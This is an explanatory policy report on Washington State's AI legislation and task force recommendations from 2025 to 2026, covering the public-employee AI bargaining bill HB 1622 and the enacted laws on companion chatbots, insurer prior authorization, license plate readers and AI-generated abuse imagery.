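Rep. Lisa Parshley, an Olympia Democrat, introduced HB 1622 in January 2025. She argued that when legislators banned bargaining over technology in 2002, managers were choosing "what kind of desktop, what kind of fax, what kind of phone". This slightly oversimplifies the period, since agencies were already buying large computer systems that changed people's work, though few of them could have evaluated an employee.

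The first version would have applied to any AI that affected wages, hours or other working conditions. The last version was much narrower. BillTrack50's *WA HB1622* summarizes it as applying only to AI that affected wages or performance evaluations. In the earlier example of a tool that drafts benefit letters, caseworkers would go from writing letters to checking them. That changes their working conditions, but the last version would not have covered it unless it also affected their pay or evaluations.

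The bill did not mention layoffs, so it was unclear whether it covered them. The *2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026) of the Washington Federation of State Employees (WFSE) described the bill in one place as covering AI that causes job loss, and in another as covering wages and evaluations. The second description matches the bill. A union could have argued that losing a job affects wages about as much as anything can, but an employer could have replied that legislators would have mentioned layoffs if they had meant to include them.

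The definition of AI was widened even as the trigger for bargaining narrowed. The original definition covered machine learning that uses data to train statistical models. The later one covered any machine-based system that generates outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a set of objectives. Read literally, that could include old software that follows fixed rules, like a program that recommends work schedules. Employers might therefore have had to check a lot of software to find the few systems they needed to bargain over.

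The bill also exempted updates that an outside vendor made to AI an employer already used, even if the updates affected wages or evaluations. Without some such exception, a city might have had to negotiate over software changes it did not control. But suppose the call center had bought its system only to route calls, and the vendor added employee scores a year later. The agency could have called this an exempt update. The union could have answered that using the scores was the agency's own decision, and that the bill covered decisions to adopt AI or change how it was used. Clearer wording could have exempted routine updates without exempting new uses.

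Any change would have come gradually, because existing union contracts would have stayed as they were until they expired or the parties renewed or reopened them.

### How the bill failed twice

The House passed HB 1622 on March 8, 2025, mostly along party lines, although its sponsors included five Republicans. The Senate's labor committee sent it to Ways and Means, the budget committee, at the start of April. That committee held a hearing on April 5 and scheduled a vote for April 8, but took no action, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1622*.

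The bill then went back to the House, which had to pass it again in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved it in late January. The bill needed a floor vote by 5 p.m. on February 17 but did not get one.

Legislators were not generally against more bargaining. *Labor wins in the 2026 legislative session* (2026), from the state labor council's news site, The Stand, lists seven bargaining bills among the council's priorities, five of which passed. One of the five gave union rights to network and security employees at WaTech. A separate bill requiring employers to tell workers when they use electronic monitoring for evaluations also failed, so legislators may have objected to rules on workplace technology in particular.

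Money probably mattered too. HB 1622 would have become void unless legislators funded it by June 30, 2026, and the state had a budget shortfall. The bill had also stalled in the Senate once already, which gave House leaders less reason to spend floor time on it.

### Cost, delay and control

Cities, counties, business groups and technology companies opposed the bill. Their most basic objection was about who should decide which tools to use. The Association of Washington Cities argued in *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House* (2026) that unions should not "dictate" a city's tools, and that elected leaders had never before had to bargain over a business decision.

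"Dictate" is too strong, since most employers could have turned the union down. The claim that this would be a first is also hard to reconcile with the commission's test, which can already require bargaining over a decision if it mostly concerns working conditions. The cities' argument is stronger for police and firefighters. If adopting AI became a mandatory subject of bargaining for them, an arbitrator might decide whether a police department could use a scoring system. Teresa Taylor of the Washington Council of Police and Sheriffs testified for the bill.

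The bill would have changed more than unions suggested. WFSE said it "simply moves when that initial bargaining happens" from after the decision to before it. For state employees, it would also have added a bargaining subject that the law now forbids, whether to use the system at all. Opponents similarly told the House labor committee that the bill did more than require a conversation.

James Cockburn of the Washington Public Ports Association, who testified neither for nor against the bill, said bargaining might delay the benefits if a port wanted to use AI to make its work safer. That is a fair concern about a tool that is ready to use and affects pay or evaluations. The bill would not have applied to a tool that only warned crane operators of people nearby, unless managers also used its records to evaluate the operators.

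April Sims, president of the Washington State Labor Council, told the task force in November 2025 that under current law, bargaining happens after implementation. That is now less true for generative AI in state agencies, because six months' notice gives a union time to start talks before the launch, though not necessarily to finish them.

On cost, the two sides were partly talking about different employers. WFSE said the state's estimate came mainly from an assumption that agencies would have to catalog all the AI they already used. The union had three answers:

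- agencies should already know which tools affect workers, because they must bargain over those effects
- WaTech's AI policy already makes agencies list their AI tools, without extra money
- OFM had given Parshley an amendment that WFSE believed would remove most of the cost

The second answer is good for the state but not for cities, which WaTech's policy does not bind. A small city might have no such list, and even a complete list would not show which tools affect pay. AWC (2025) also cited the burden of adding a subject to contract negotiations and the possible loss of access to the best tools. But AWC later overstated the bill's reach when it warned about bargaining over "every tool that incorporates AI", because a program that transcribes council meetings would rarely affect anyone's wages or evaluation.

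AWC offered an alternative, a requirement to notify and consult affected employees outside collective bargaining, which resembles the notice part of the agency AI proposal. Employees would find out about a tool and could object to it, but they would have less power to hold a city to its promises, because promises made in a consultation are not part of a union contract.

WFSE also argued that private-sector workers can already bargain over AI and that public servants would be left behind. Private employers face no ban like the one on state agencies, but federal labor law lets them make some business decisions without bargaining. The comparison therefore supports lifting the state's ban better than it supports making every public employer bargain over AI. A narrower bill could have lifted the ban and let the commission apply its usual test to state agencies. Cities would have had little reason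 to object, since that bill would have changed nothing for them.

Parshley called OFM's directive an "excellent first step" but wanted a law that would bind future administrations. This is one of the unions' stronger arguments, because a law would be harder to undo and the directive gives workers no say over whether an agency adopts a system.

### Cherika Carter's proposal to the task force

Cherika Carter, the labor council's secretary treasurer, had testified for HB 1622 in 2025. She presented the bargaining proposal to the task force on April 10, 2026, almost two months after the bill died. The proposal covered AI that directly affects wages, performance evaluations or job security. The job security provision addressed layoffs, where HB 1622 had left a gap.

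Citizen Portal reported that Carter called the proposal targeted and said workers needed a say "before the decision is made". Carter, a former pharmacy technician, said union representation had helped her when new technologies arrived. Her experience shows that bargaining and new technology can be compatible, but one workplace is not enough to establish how often bargaining delays a useful tool or improves a bad one.

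Opponents gave the example of AI that helps find leaks faster, which bargaining might delay. Whether bargaining would have delayed it depends on what else the tool does. If it tells a water crew where to dig, it affects nobody's evaluation. If it lets a city cut its inspectors from ten to six, it affects job security, and the loss of those four jobs would be a good reason to negotiate first. If it only reduces the crew's overtime by an hour a month, it does affect pay, but few people would want to negotiate for months over that.

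Several members made the serious complaint that the draft lacked citations and clear thresholds for when an employer must bargain. The missing citations were easier to fix than the missing thresholds. The draft could have set the threshold at a minimum loss of pay, any layoff, or any use of a score in discipline. Copying HB 1622 would not have solved the threshold problem, because the bill also did not say how large an effect on wages had to be.

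Another objection was that union members might have to wait for a helpful tool that their nonunion colleagues could use right away. That could happen, but nonunion employees could also get a harmful system first, with no chance to negotiate over it. Collective bargaining on any subject, including pay, leads to differences like these.

### Why it lost so badly

At the vote on April 24, members warned that the proposal would impose large new costs and could conflict with management rights. A conflict with management rights was true almost by definition, since the proposal was meant to take one decision out of management's sole control. The reported debate includes no estimate of the costs.

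The agency AI proposal, which included six months' notice, had lost only 8 to 9. At least five of its eight supporters did not vote for the bargaining proposal, and at least one must have voted against it, because only 11 of the 19 members had not supported notice. The most likely reason is that notice leaves the decision with the employer, while the bargaining proposal would have required a change in the law that legislators had just declined to make.

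The published tallies do not name the three supporters, but Carter is almost certainly one. The other two may be Rep. Clyde Shavers, a Democrat, and Rep. Travis Couture, a Republican, who both cosponsored HB 1622. This is a guess, and a cosponsor could still have found the task force's version too vague. If the guess is right, none of the three community advocates voted for the proposal, and neither did the Democratic senator, Marko Liias.

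### The survey of Washington workers

By January 2026 the task force had also opened an online survey about AI for people with and without jobs and for students about to look for work. The five-to-ten-minute survey asked how familiar people were with AI tools, what they thought of them, and how they expected AI to affect their work, according to The Stand's *How does AI impact you?* (2026). The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) published the results on July 1 with the final report, more than two months after the vote on bargaining.

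Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, and one place it appeared was the labor council's news site, in an article that ended with advice on joining a union. People who are worried or enthusiastic about AI are more likely to respond than people who rarely think about it. So if, say, 70 percent of respondents feared for their jobs, the share among all Washington workers could be different. More responses would not correct this, because the same kinds of people could still be missing.

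Such a survey can show what kinds of problems people have. If several nurses describe the same fault in a scheduling system, the state has reason to investigate, even if those nurses aren't typical. Respondents could also leave an email address for follow-up questions. The survey is much less useful for deciding whether public employees should bargain over AI, because its questions were about AI and work in general.

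A survey with a random sample is a better measure of how common these worries are. The Washington State Standard reported that the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel randomly, found in late 2024 that more than half of US workers were worried about AI's future effect on the workplace, and about a third thought it would lead to fewer jobs. Those figures are two years old and cover the whole country, not just Washington.

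### The labor council's resolution

The labor movement's demands grew after the April vote. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026), dated July 23, calls for every worker in the state to have the right to bargain over the decision to adopt AI that affects wages, hours or working conditions. HB 1622 originally had the same broad trigger for bargaining. The resolution would also have the council support removing AI from the technology that management rights laws cover.

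The resolution's reference to "every worker" goes beyond what Washington can deliver, because federal law governs bargaining for most private employees. The resolution also says state law prevents public servants from bargaining over any technology, which is true for state civil service workers but not for city and county employees.

The resolution also calls for a state retraining program for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and would have the council look into funding it with a tax on contracts and subscriptions that include AI. It backs a requirement for human involvement when automated systems make employment decisions. The call center could meet that requirement by having a supervisor review each score, without negotiating over whether to keep scores at all.

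The resolution calls refusing to bargain with public employees over AI "inherently anti-worker". It would have the council pass that message to labor-backed officials, including the governor, when an affected union asks. This puts some pressure on Democrats, who control both chambers and let HB 1622 die without a vote in 2026. The bill cannot carry over into the new Legislature, so supporters will need to introduce a new one in 2027.

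## What did the task force endorse, and how much of it became law?

The task force endorsed eleven recommendations in two years. Legislators enacted four in whole or in part, considered four others without passing them, and had no bill on the remaining three. *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), written for an association of insurance agents, matches each recommendation to any corresponding bill. Its totals agree with those of the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

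| Recommendation | Adopted | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | December 2024 | SB 5105 | Enacted |
| AI in health insurers' prior authorization | September 2025 | SB 5395 | Enacted |
| Police disclosure of AI use | August 2025 | SB 6002 | Enacted in part, for license plate readers only |
| Companion chatbots | April 2026 | HB 2225 | Enacted a month before the task force's vote |
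| Governance of high-risk AI | September 2025 | HB 2157, SB 6284 | No floor vote in either chamber |
| Disclosure of training data | September 2025 | HB 1168 | Died |
| Grants for AI innovation | September 2025 | HB 1833 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Guidelines for AI in the workplace | September 2025 | Amendment to HB 1833 | Rejected in committee |
| NIST's principles for trustworthy AI | August 2025 | None | – |
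| More money for science and AI education | September 2025 | None | – |
| Permanent advisory body | April 2026 | None | – |

The count probably overstates the task force's influence. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the chatbot law before the members voted to recommend one. The insurance bill had been before the Legislature since early 2025, months before the task force endorsed the idea, and the police bill came mainly from concerns about immigration enforcement. SB 5105 is the strongest evidence of influence. Members approved the corresponding recommendation on December 16, 2024, according to the Washington State AI Task Force (2024), and the bill was moving through the Senate by late January.

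Legislators had introduced two of the stalled bills, HB 1168 and HB 1833, before the task force endorsed their contents. The workplace recommendation never had its own bill.

### Companion chatbots

HB 2225 will probably affect AI companies more than the other three laws will. Ferguson asked for the bill, which passed the House 74 to 21 and the Senate 43 to 5. He signed it on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

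The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law exempts many customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, simple voice-controlled speakers and narrow educational tools.

That definition may cover much more than apps sold as companions. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites HB 2225 as a prime example of a broad definition and points out that people often use all-purpose services like ChatGPT as companions. A general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could easily fit. The business exemption covers only bots that do business tasks and nothing else, so it would not apply to a chatbot that both writes spreadsheets and talks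 someone through a divorce.

The operator of a companion chatbot must:

- tell users that it is not human, at the start and at least every three hours
- take reasonable steps to stop it from claiming to be human
- have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring people to crisis services
- publish that protocol, with the number of crisis referrals in the previous year

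The law gives minors more protection by requiring the notice every hour, so in a five-hour conversation a minor would see it at least five times and an adult at least twice. For minors, operators must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. The law's examples of these techniques include acting hurt when a user wants to leave, encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

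These extra protections apply only if the operator aims the chatbot at minors or knows that a user is under 18. The law does not require age checks, and operators have some incentive not to learn users' ages, so a 15-year-old who signs up as an adult could receive none of the protections.

Washington's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Washington requires a notice every time, while California requires one only where a reasonable person might be misled, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The firm also found that California does less to address manipulative techniques.

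The task force's draft recommendation, which Crystal Leatherman presented on April 10, went further than HB 2225. It emphasized human oversight, independent testing and privacy safeguards for minors, according to Citizen Portal's *Task force endorses guardrails for AI 'companion' chatbots, emphasizes minors' protections* (2026). HB 2225 has no rules on testing or data privacy, and it lets operators automate their crisis responses. If the adopted recommendation kept those points from the draft, legislators have enacted only part of it.

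Enforcement could be expensive for companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the law "blood in the water for the plaintiffs' bar". A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and affected consumers can sue. Consumers can recover actual damages, which a court can triple up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*.

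Vague wording is a bigger problem when companies could be sued over it. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation, asked for objective requirements that a company could test. The final law still forbids "excessive praise" designed to foster attachment, and two juries could easily disagree about how much praise is excessive. A precise limit, such as three compliments an hour, would be easier to follow but easy to get around.

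### AI in health insurance decisions

In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether to pay for it. Insurers increasingly use AI to compare doctors' requests with clinical guidelines. Many of these requests hardly need a decision. The interim report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force cited a 2021 state study that found insurers approved every request for 75 percent of the service codes that required authorization.

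The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) lets an insurer's software approve a doctor's request for care without human review. Before the insurer can deny a request as unnecessary, a licensed clinician has to consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The sponsor, Sen. Tina Orwall, said that "only physicians" should be able to deny care, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). The law also lets other licensed health professionals do so within their scope of practice.

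A clinician could still simply agree with the software. The task force had warned that people tend to trust a computer over contrary evidence. A clinician who reviews 120 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each one. Clicking "deny" without reading the file would break the law, but a patient would have trouble proving it.

The law has a few safeguards that might help. An insurer's AI cannot base its decisions only on data about groups of patients. Insurers must periodically review how their AI performs, and the state insurance commissioner can audit their policies and procedures for using it. According to BillTrack50 (2026), insurers must also report their use of AI in denials to the commissioner. If those reports are detailed enough to show how often each insurer's clinicians agree with the software, a rate of 99.9 percent would be a good reason to look more closely.

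SB 5395 covers private insurers and public employees' health plans, but not yet the companies that manage care for Medicaid patients. Legislators wrote that low-income patients deserve the same protection and that they intend to add it as soon as feasible, though the law sets no date.

Both chambers passed the bill without a no vote. According to the state doctors' association (WSMA, 2026), it developed the bill with the state hospitals' association (WSHA) and a surgeons' group. The bill had stalled in 2025 because of the state budget, and WSHA worked with legislators and agencies to reduce its cost. Most of the law took effect on June 11, 2026.

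### Police use of AI

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) regulates automated license plate readers, which are cameras and software that turn pictures of plates into searchable text. The Attorney General's Office describes it as a law that requires police to disclose their use of AI, but the bill never mentions AI.

The task force had asked for police agencies to publicly disclose all the AI technologies they use, and for officers to attest to checking any report that AI wrote or heavily edited. SB 6002 requires disclosure for only one technology, which leaves out software that predicts where crimes will happen, for example. The bill does not address attestation. Washington already had a separate law on facial recognition.

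AI-written police reports are arguably the more urgent problem, since an invented detail can end up as evidence in court. The King County prosecutor's office has told police it won't accept them, but that policy covers only one county.

On plate readers themselves, the law goes well beyond disclosure:

- Agencies must register their systems with the attorney general and, by December 2027, adopt policies and begin publishing annual reports that include camera locations.
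- They must generally delete the data after 21 days.
- They cannot use the readers for immigration enforcement, or collect data around schools, courts, food banks or places of worship.
- An officer cannot stop a car just because the system reports a match.

The Association of Washington Cities' *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026) traces the bill to fears that federal immigration agencies could get Washington's data, and to a large number of public records requests that cost cities money. These concerns help explain the bill's restrictions on immigration enforcement and data retention. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 10 and the House 84 to 10, and took effect when Ferguson signed it on March 30. The task force's recommendation may have added some support, but legislators had plenty of other reasons to act.

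### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

A 2024 law had already made it a crime to create or possess fabricated sexual images of an identifiable child. Prosecutors had to establish who the child was, which is impossible if the child does not exist. The task force recommended removing that requirement.

The Washington State Legislature's *Second Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5105* (2025) kept the rule for identifiable children, but a fabricated image can now also be illegal if it is obscene, even when nobody can identify the child. An image is obscene if, by community standards, it appeals to a prurient interest and is patently offensive, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The state does not have to show that a child in an obscene image exists. Prosecutors also get ten years to bring many of these charges, up from three.

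Defense lawyers argued that this could violate the First Amendment, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2ESSB 5105* (2026). A federal court had struck down an earlier law against virtual images because making them did not involve a real child. Supporters replied that the earlier law had no obscenity test and that a later federal law with one had survived. Supporters seem to have the better argument about the law as written, though a court could still find that a particular image is not obscene. The House passed the bill 93 to 0, and Ferguson signed it on March 25, according to BillSponsor's *Washington Senate Bill 5105* (2026).

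### The permanent advisory body

The members' other new recommendation in April was a permanent body on AI and emerging technology. It would advise lawmakers and agencies that lack their own experts, and watch for unforeseen harms. By August 2026, no legislator had introduced a bill to create it. Citizen Portal wrongly concluded that the task force had "left a standing advisory body in place", when the members had only recommended one.

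The subcommittee's original idea seems to have been stronger. Mary Joyce, the policy consultant who also commented on the data center proposal, complained on April 24 that members had changed an oversight body into an advisory one, "watering down the power of that body". Depending on the powers legislators gave it, an oversight body might have been able to demand documents, inspect systems or order an agency to stop using one, while an advisory body can publish its findings but can't make anyone act on them.

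According to Citizen Portal's *Task force backs a permanent advisory body to monitor AI* (2026), members preferred an advisory role to oversight partly because WaTech already does related work for state agencies. This is a reasonable concern within state government, where an agency might not know which body to obey if WaTech approved a tool and an oversight body then rejected it. It is a weaker reason to avoid oversight of private companies, which WaTech does not regulate. Making the body advisory may also have helped the proposal pass, since it won 15 votes two weeks later at a meeting where three other proposals failed.

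Members discussed housing the body in the Attorney General's Office, WaTech or the Department of Commerce. Each would probably give it a different emphasis, since the Attorney General's Office enforces consumer and civil rights law, WaTech knows how agencies buy and run software, and Commerce is closer to businesses. Members also considered a temporary arrangement between agencies.

Members wanted the body to have a permanent budget but did not settle who would fund it, and they recognized that the Legislature might have to provide the money later. Without funding, the body could end up as a few volunteers who meet four times a year, which would be little help to an agency that needs a product tested.

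Other states have trouble with this too. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers surveyed 33 states and territories about the officials who lead their work on AI. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reported that 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent named a lack of staff as one of their biggest problems. Just over half could enforce their state's AI policies. The survey covered individual officials rather than advisory bodies, but its results suggest that creating a position is easier than funding it or giving it authority.

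In the meantime, the Attorney General's Office is setting up a Tech Policy Team under Yuki Ishizuka, who chaired the task force. The team will study emerging technologies and consult outside experts. It can continue much of the task force's research, but it works for one elected official, while the task force gave votes to a union leader, a Microsoft executive and legislators from both parties. Companies might also be more guarded with an office that can sue them.

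### Did the narrow measures pass because they were narrow?

In August 2026, task force members and outside experts discussed the final report at AI House, a startup incubator in Seattle. The moderator, Ryan Burns of the group Responsible AI Washington, said the recommendations that had become law covered narrower uses of AI, while those that had not were "a lot bigger". GeekWire (2026) reported that Ishizuka largely agreed. Ishizuka said the bills that passed dealt with particular sectors where the harm to consumers was clearer, and that "it's harder to connect broader governance or transparency bills to harm to people".

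HB 2157, for example, would have required developers and users of AI in hiring, lending, housing and other high-risk areas to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. People who are denied an apartment because of an algorithm may never know it, so few of them will testify in Olympia, while a parent whose child was hurt after months of talking to a chatbot can tell legislators exactly what happened.

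Ishizuka's explanation is probably right about that bill, but the wider pattern has exceptions. The grant program was narrow, imposed no rules on the industry, and received 14 task force votes with none against, yet it failed in the Senate's budget committee. Requiring officers to check AI-written reports was also a narrow proposal, and it addressed an obvious harm, but legislators left it out of SB 6002.

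HB 1170, which requires notices about AI-generated content and isn't aimed at one sector, became law and takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2026). It was not one of the task force's recommendations, so it doesn't contradict Burns's observation about the list, but it does suggest that a more general transparency bill can pass.

Cost and organized support may explain which bills passed as much as their narrow scope does. SB 5395 failed in 2025 and passed after its supporters cut its cost. All four enacted bills had influential allies. The governor requested one, doctors and hospitals helped write another, police and prosecutors testified for SB 5105, and the sponsor of SB 6002 worked on it with cities and others. The training data and high-risk bills faced heavier opposition from technology companies, which said a patchwork of state rules raises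 their legal costs.

Harsher penalties do not seem to explain why HB 2157 failed. According to Brewer, the bill would have let courts order a company to change its conduct but not award damages. HB 2225 allows damages, and it passed easily.

### The cost for small companies

Most of the audience at AI House were founders of small startups, and several asked the task force to consider what compliance would cost them. Jacob Colker, who runs AI House, said that a startup with five people cannot handle as much legal and regulatory work as a trillion-dollar company. He is right, and many compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the company. A $50,000 legal review, for example, would take a tenth of the revenue of a startup that brings in $500,000, but a negligible share of Microsoft's.

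The cost would depend heavily on the rule, though. Many startups build on another company's model instead of training their own, so a requirement to describe training data might create little work for them. A rule on high-risk uses would apply to a startup that sells hiring software, even if another company built the model.

Jai Jaisimha, a former startup founder who helped start the Transparency Coalition, warned against exempting some developers. He said that claims of trade secrets or of having too much data to disclose imply that the normal rules for software don't apply to AI, and that disclosure is standard in other industries. But the task force's recommendation on training data would not have required developers to reveal trade secrets or other legally protected information. That could have become a large loophole if companies had decided for themselves what qualified.

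A small company can also do serious harm, since a chatbot from a five-person startup can encourage a teenager's self-harm just as one from Meta can. Giving small companies simpler paperwork or more time to comply would be safer than exempting them entirely. The task force had proposed something similar in its workplace recommendation, with duties that depended on a company's size and industry.

Rep. Mia Gregerson, a Democrat who sponsored some of the broader bills, was less worried about moving too fast. She told GeekWire that a state with so many technology companies has a bigger responsibility to regulate them. "We are so behind," she said. California already requires developers to disclose training data, and several states have laws on high-risk AI.

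Rep. Clyde Shavers, who served on the task force, is drafting a compromise for 2027. The compromise would give companies that test for risks and disclose the known ones some protection from product liability lawsuits, though a plaintiff could overcome that protection with evidence. It would also let companies test products for up to 18 months with relief from some rules. HB 2157 and SB 6284 will probably return as well, although HB 2157's sponsor, Rep. Cindy Ryu, has left the House to run for the Senate.

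### Pressure from the federal government

Federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. In 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision. Attorney General Nick Brown had joined other states' attorneys general in opposing it.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order calling on Congress to replace state AI laws with a "minimally-burdensome" national policy. The order also set up a federal legal team to challenge state laws and threatened to cut broadband funding to states that kept them. It does not cancel any state law by itself. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed a law that would, so Washington's statutes remained in effect.

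The order still seems to have influenced other states. Colorado, which the order named, repealed its broad AI law in spring 2026 and passed a milder one. Utah lawmakers withdrew a bill on the most advanced AI models after the administration sent them a memo criticizing it. Virginia legislators cited the federal threats when AI bills failed there. Ishizuka said that if the federal government acts, it should pass meaningful regulation and let states protect their residents.

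Washington legislators passed the chatbot, insurance and police laws about three months after the order, so it clearly did not stop them from regulating AI. The order may have hurt HB 2157, which used the same "reasonable care" standard as the Colorado law that Trump had singled out. Speakers at the panel, however, attributed the failure of broader bills to weak public interest and industry opposition.

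Federal pressure explains even less about why the task force rejected the three proposals in April. In the reported debates, opponents cited cost, management rights and the task force's scope, and nobody mentioned Trump's order. Two of the proposals were about how governments treat their own employees, and the third was mostly about power lines, water and air. None of them would have regulated how companies build or sell AI models, as the Colorado and Utah measures did. A member might still have had the order in mind, because data center rules could slow AI companies down.
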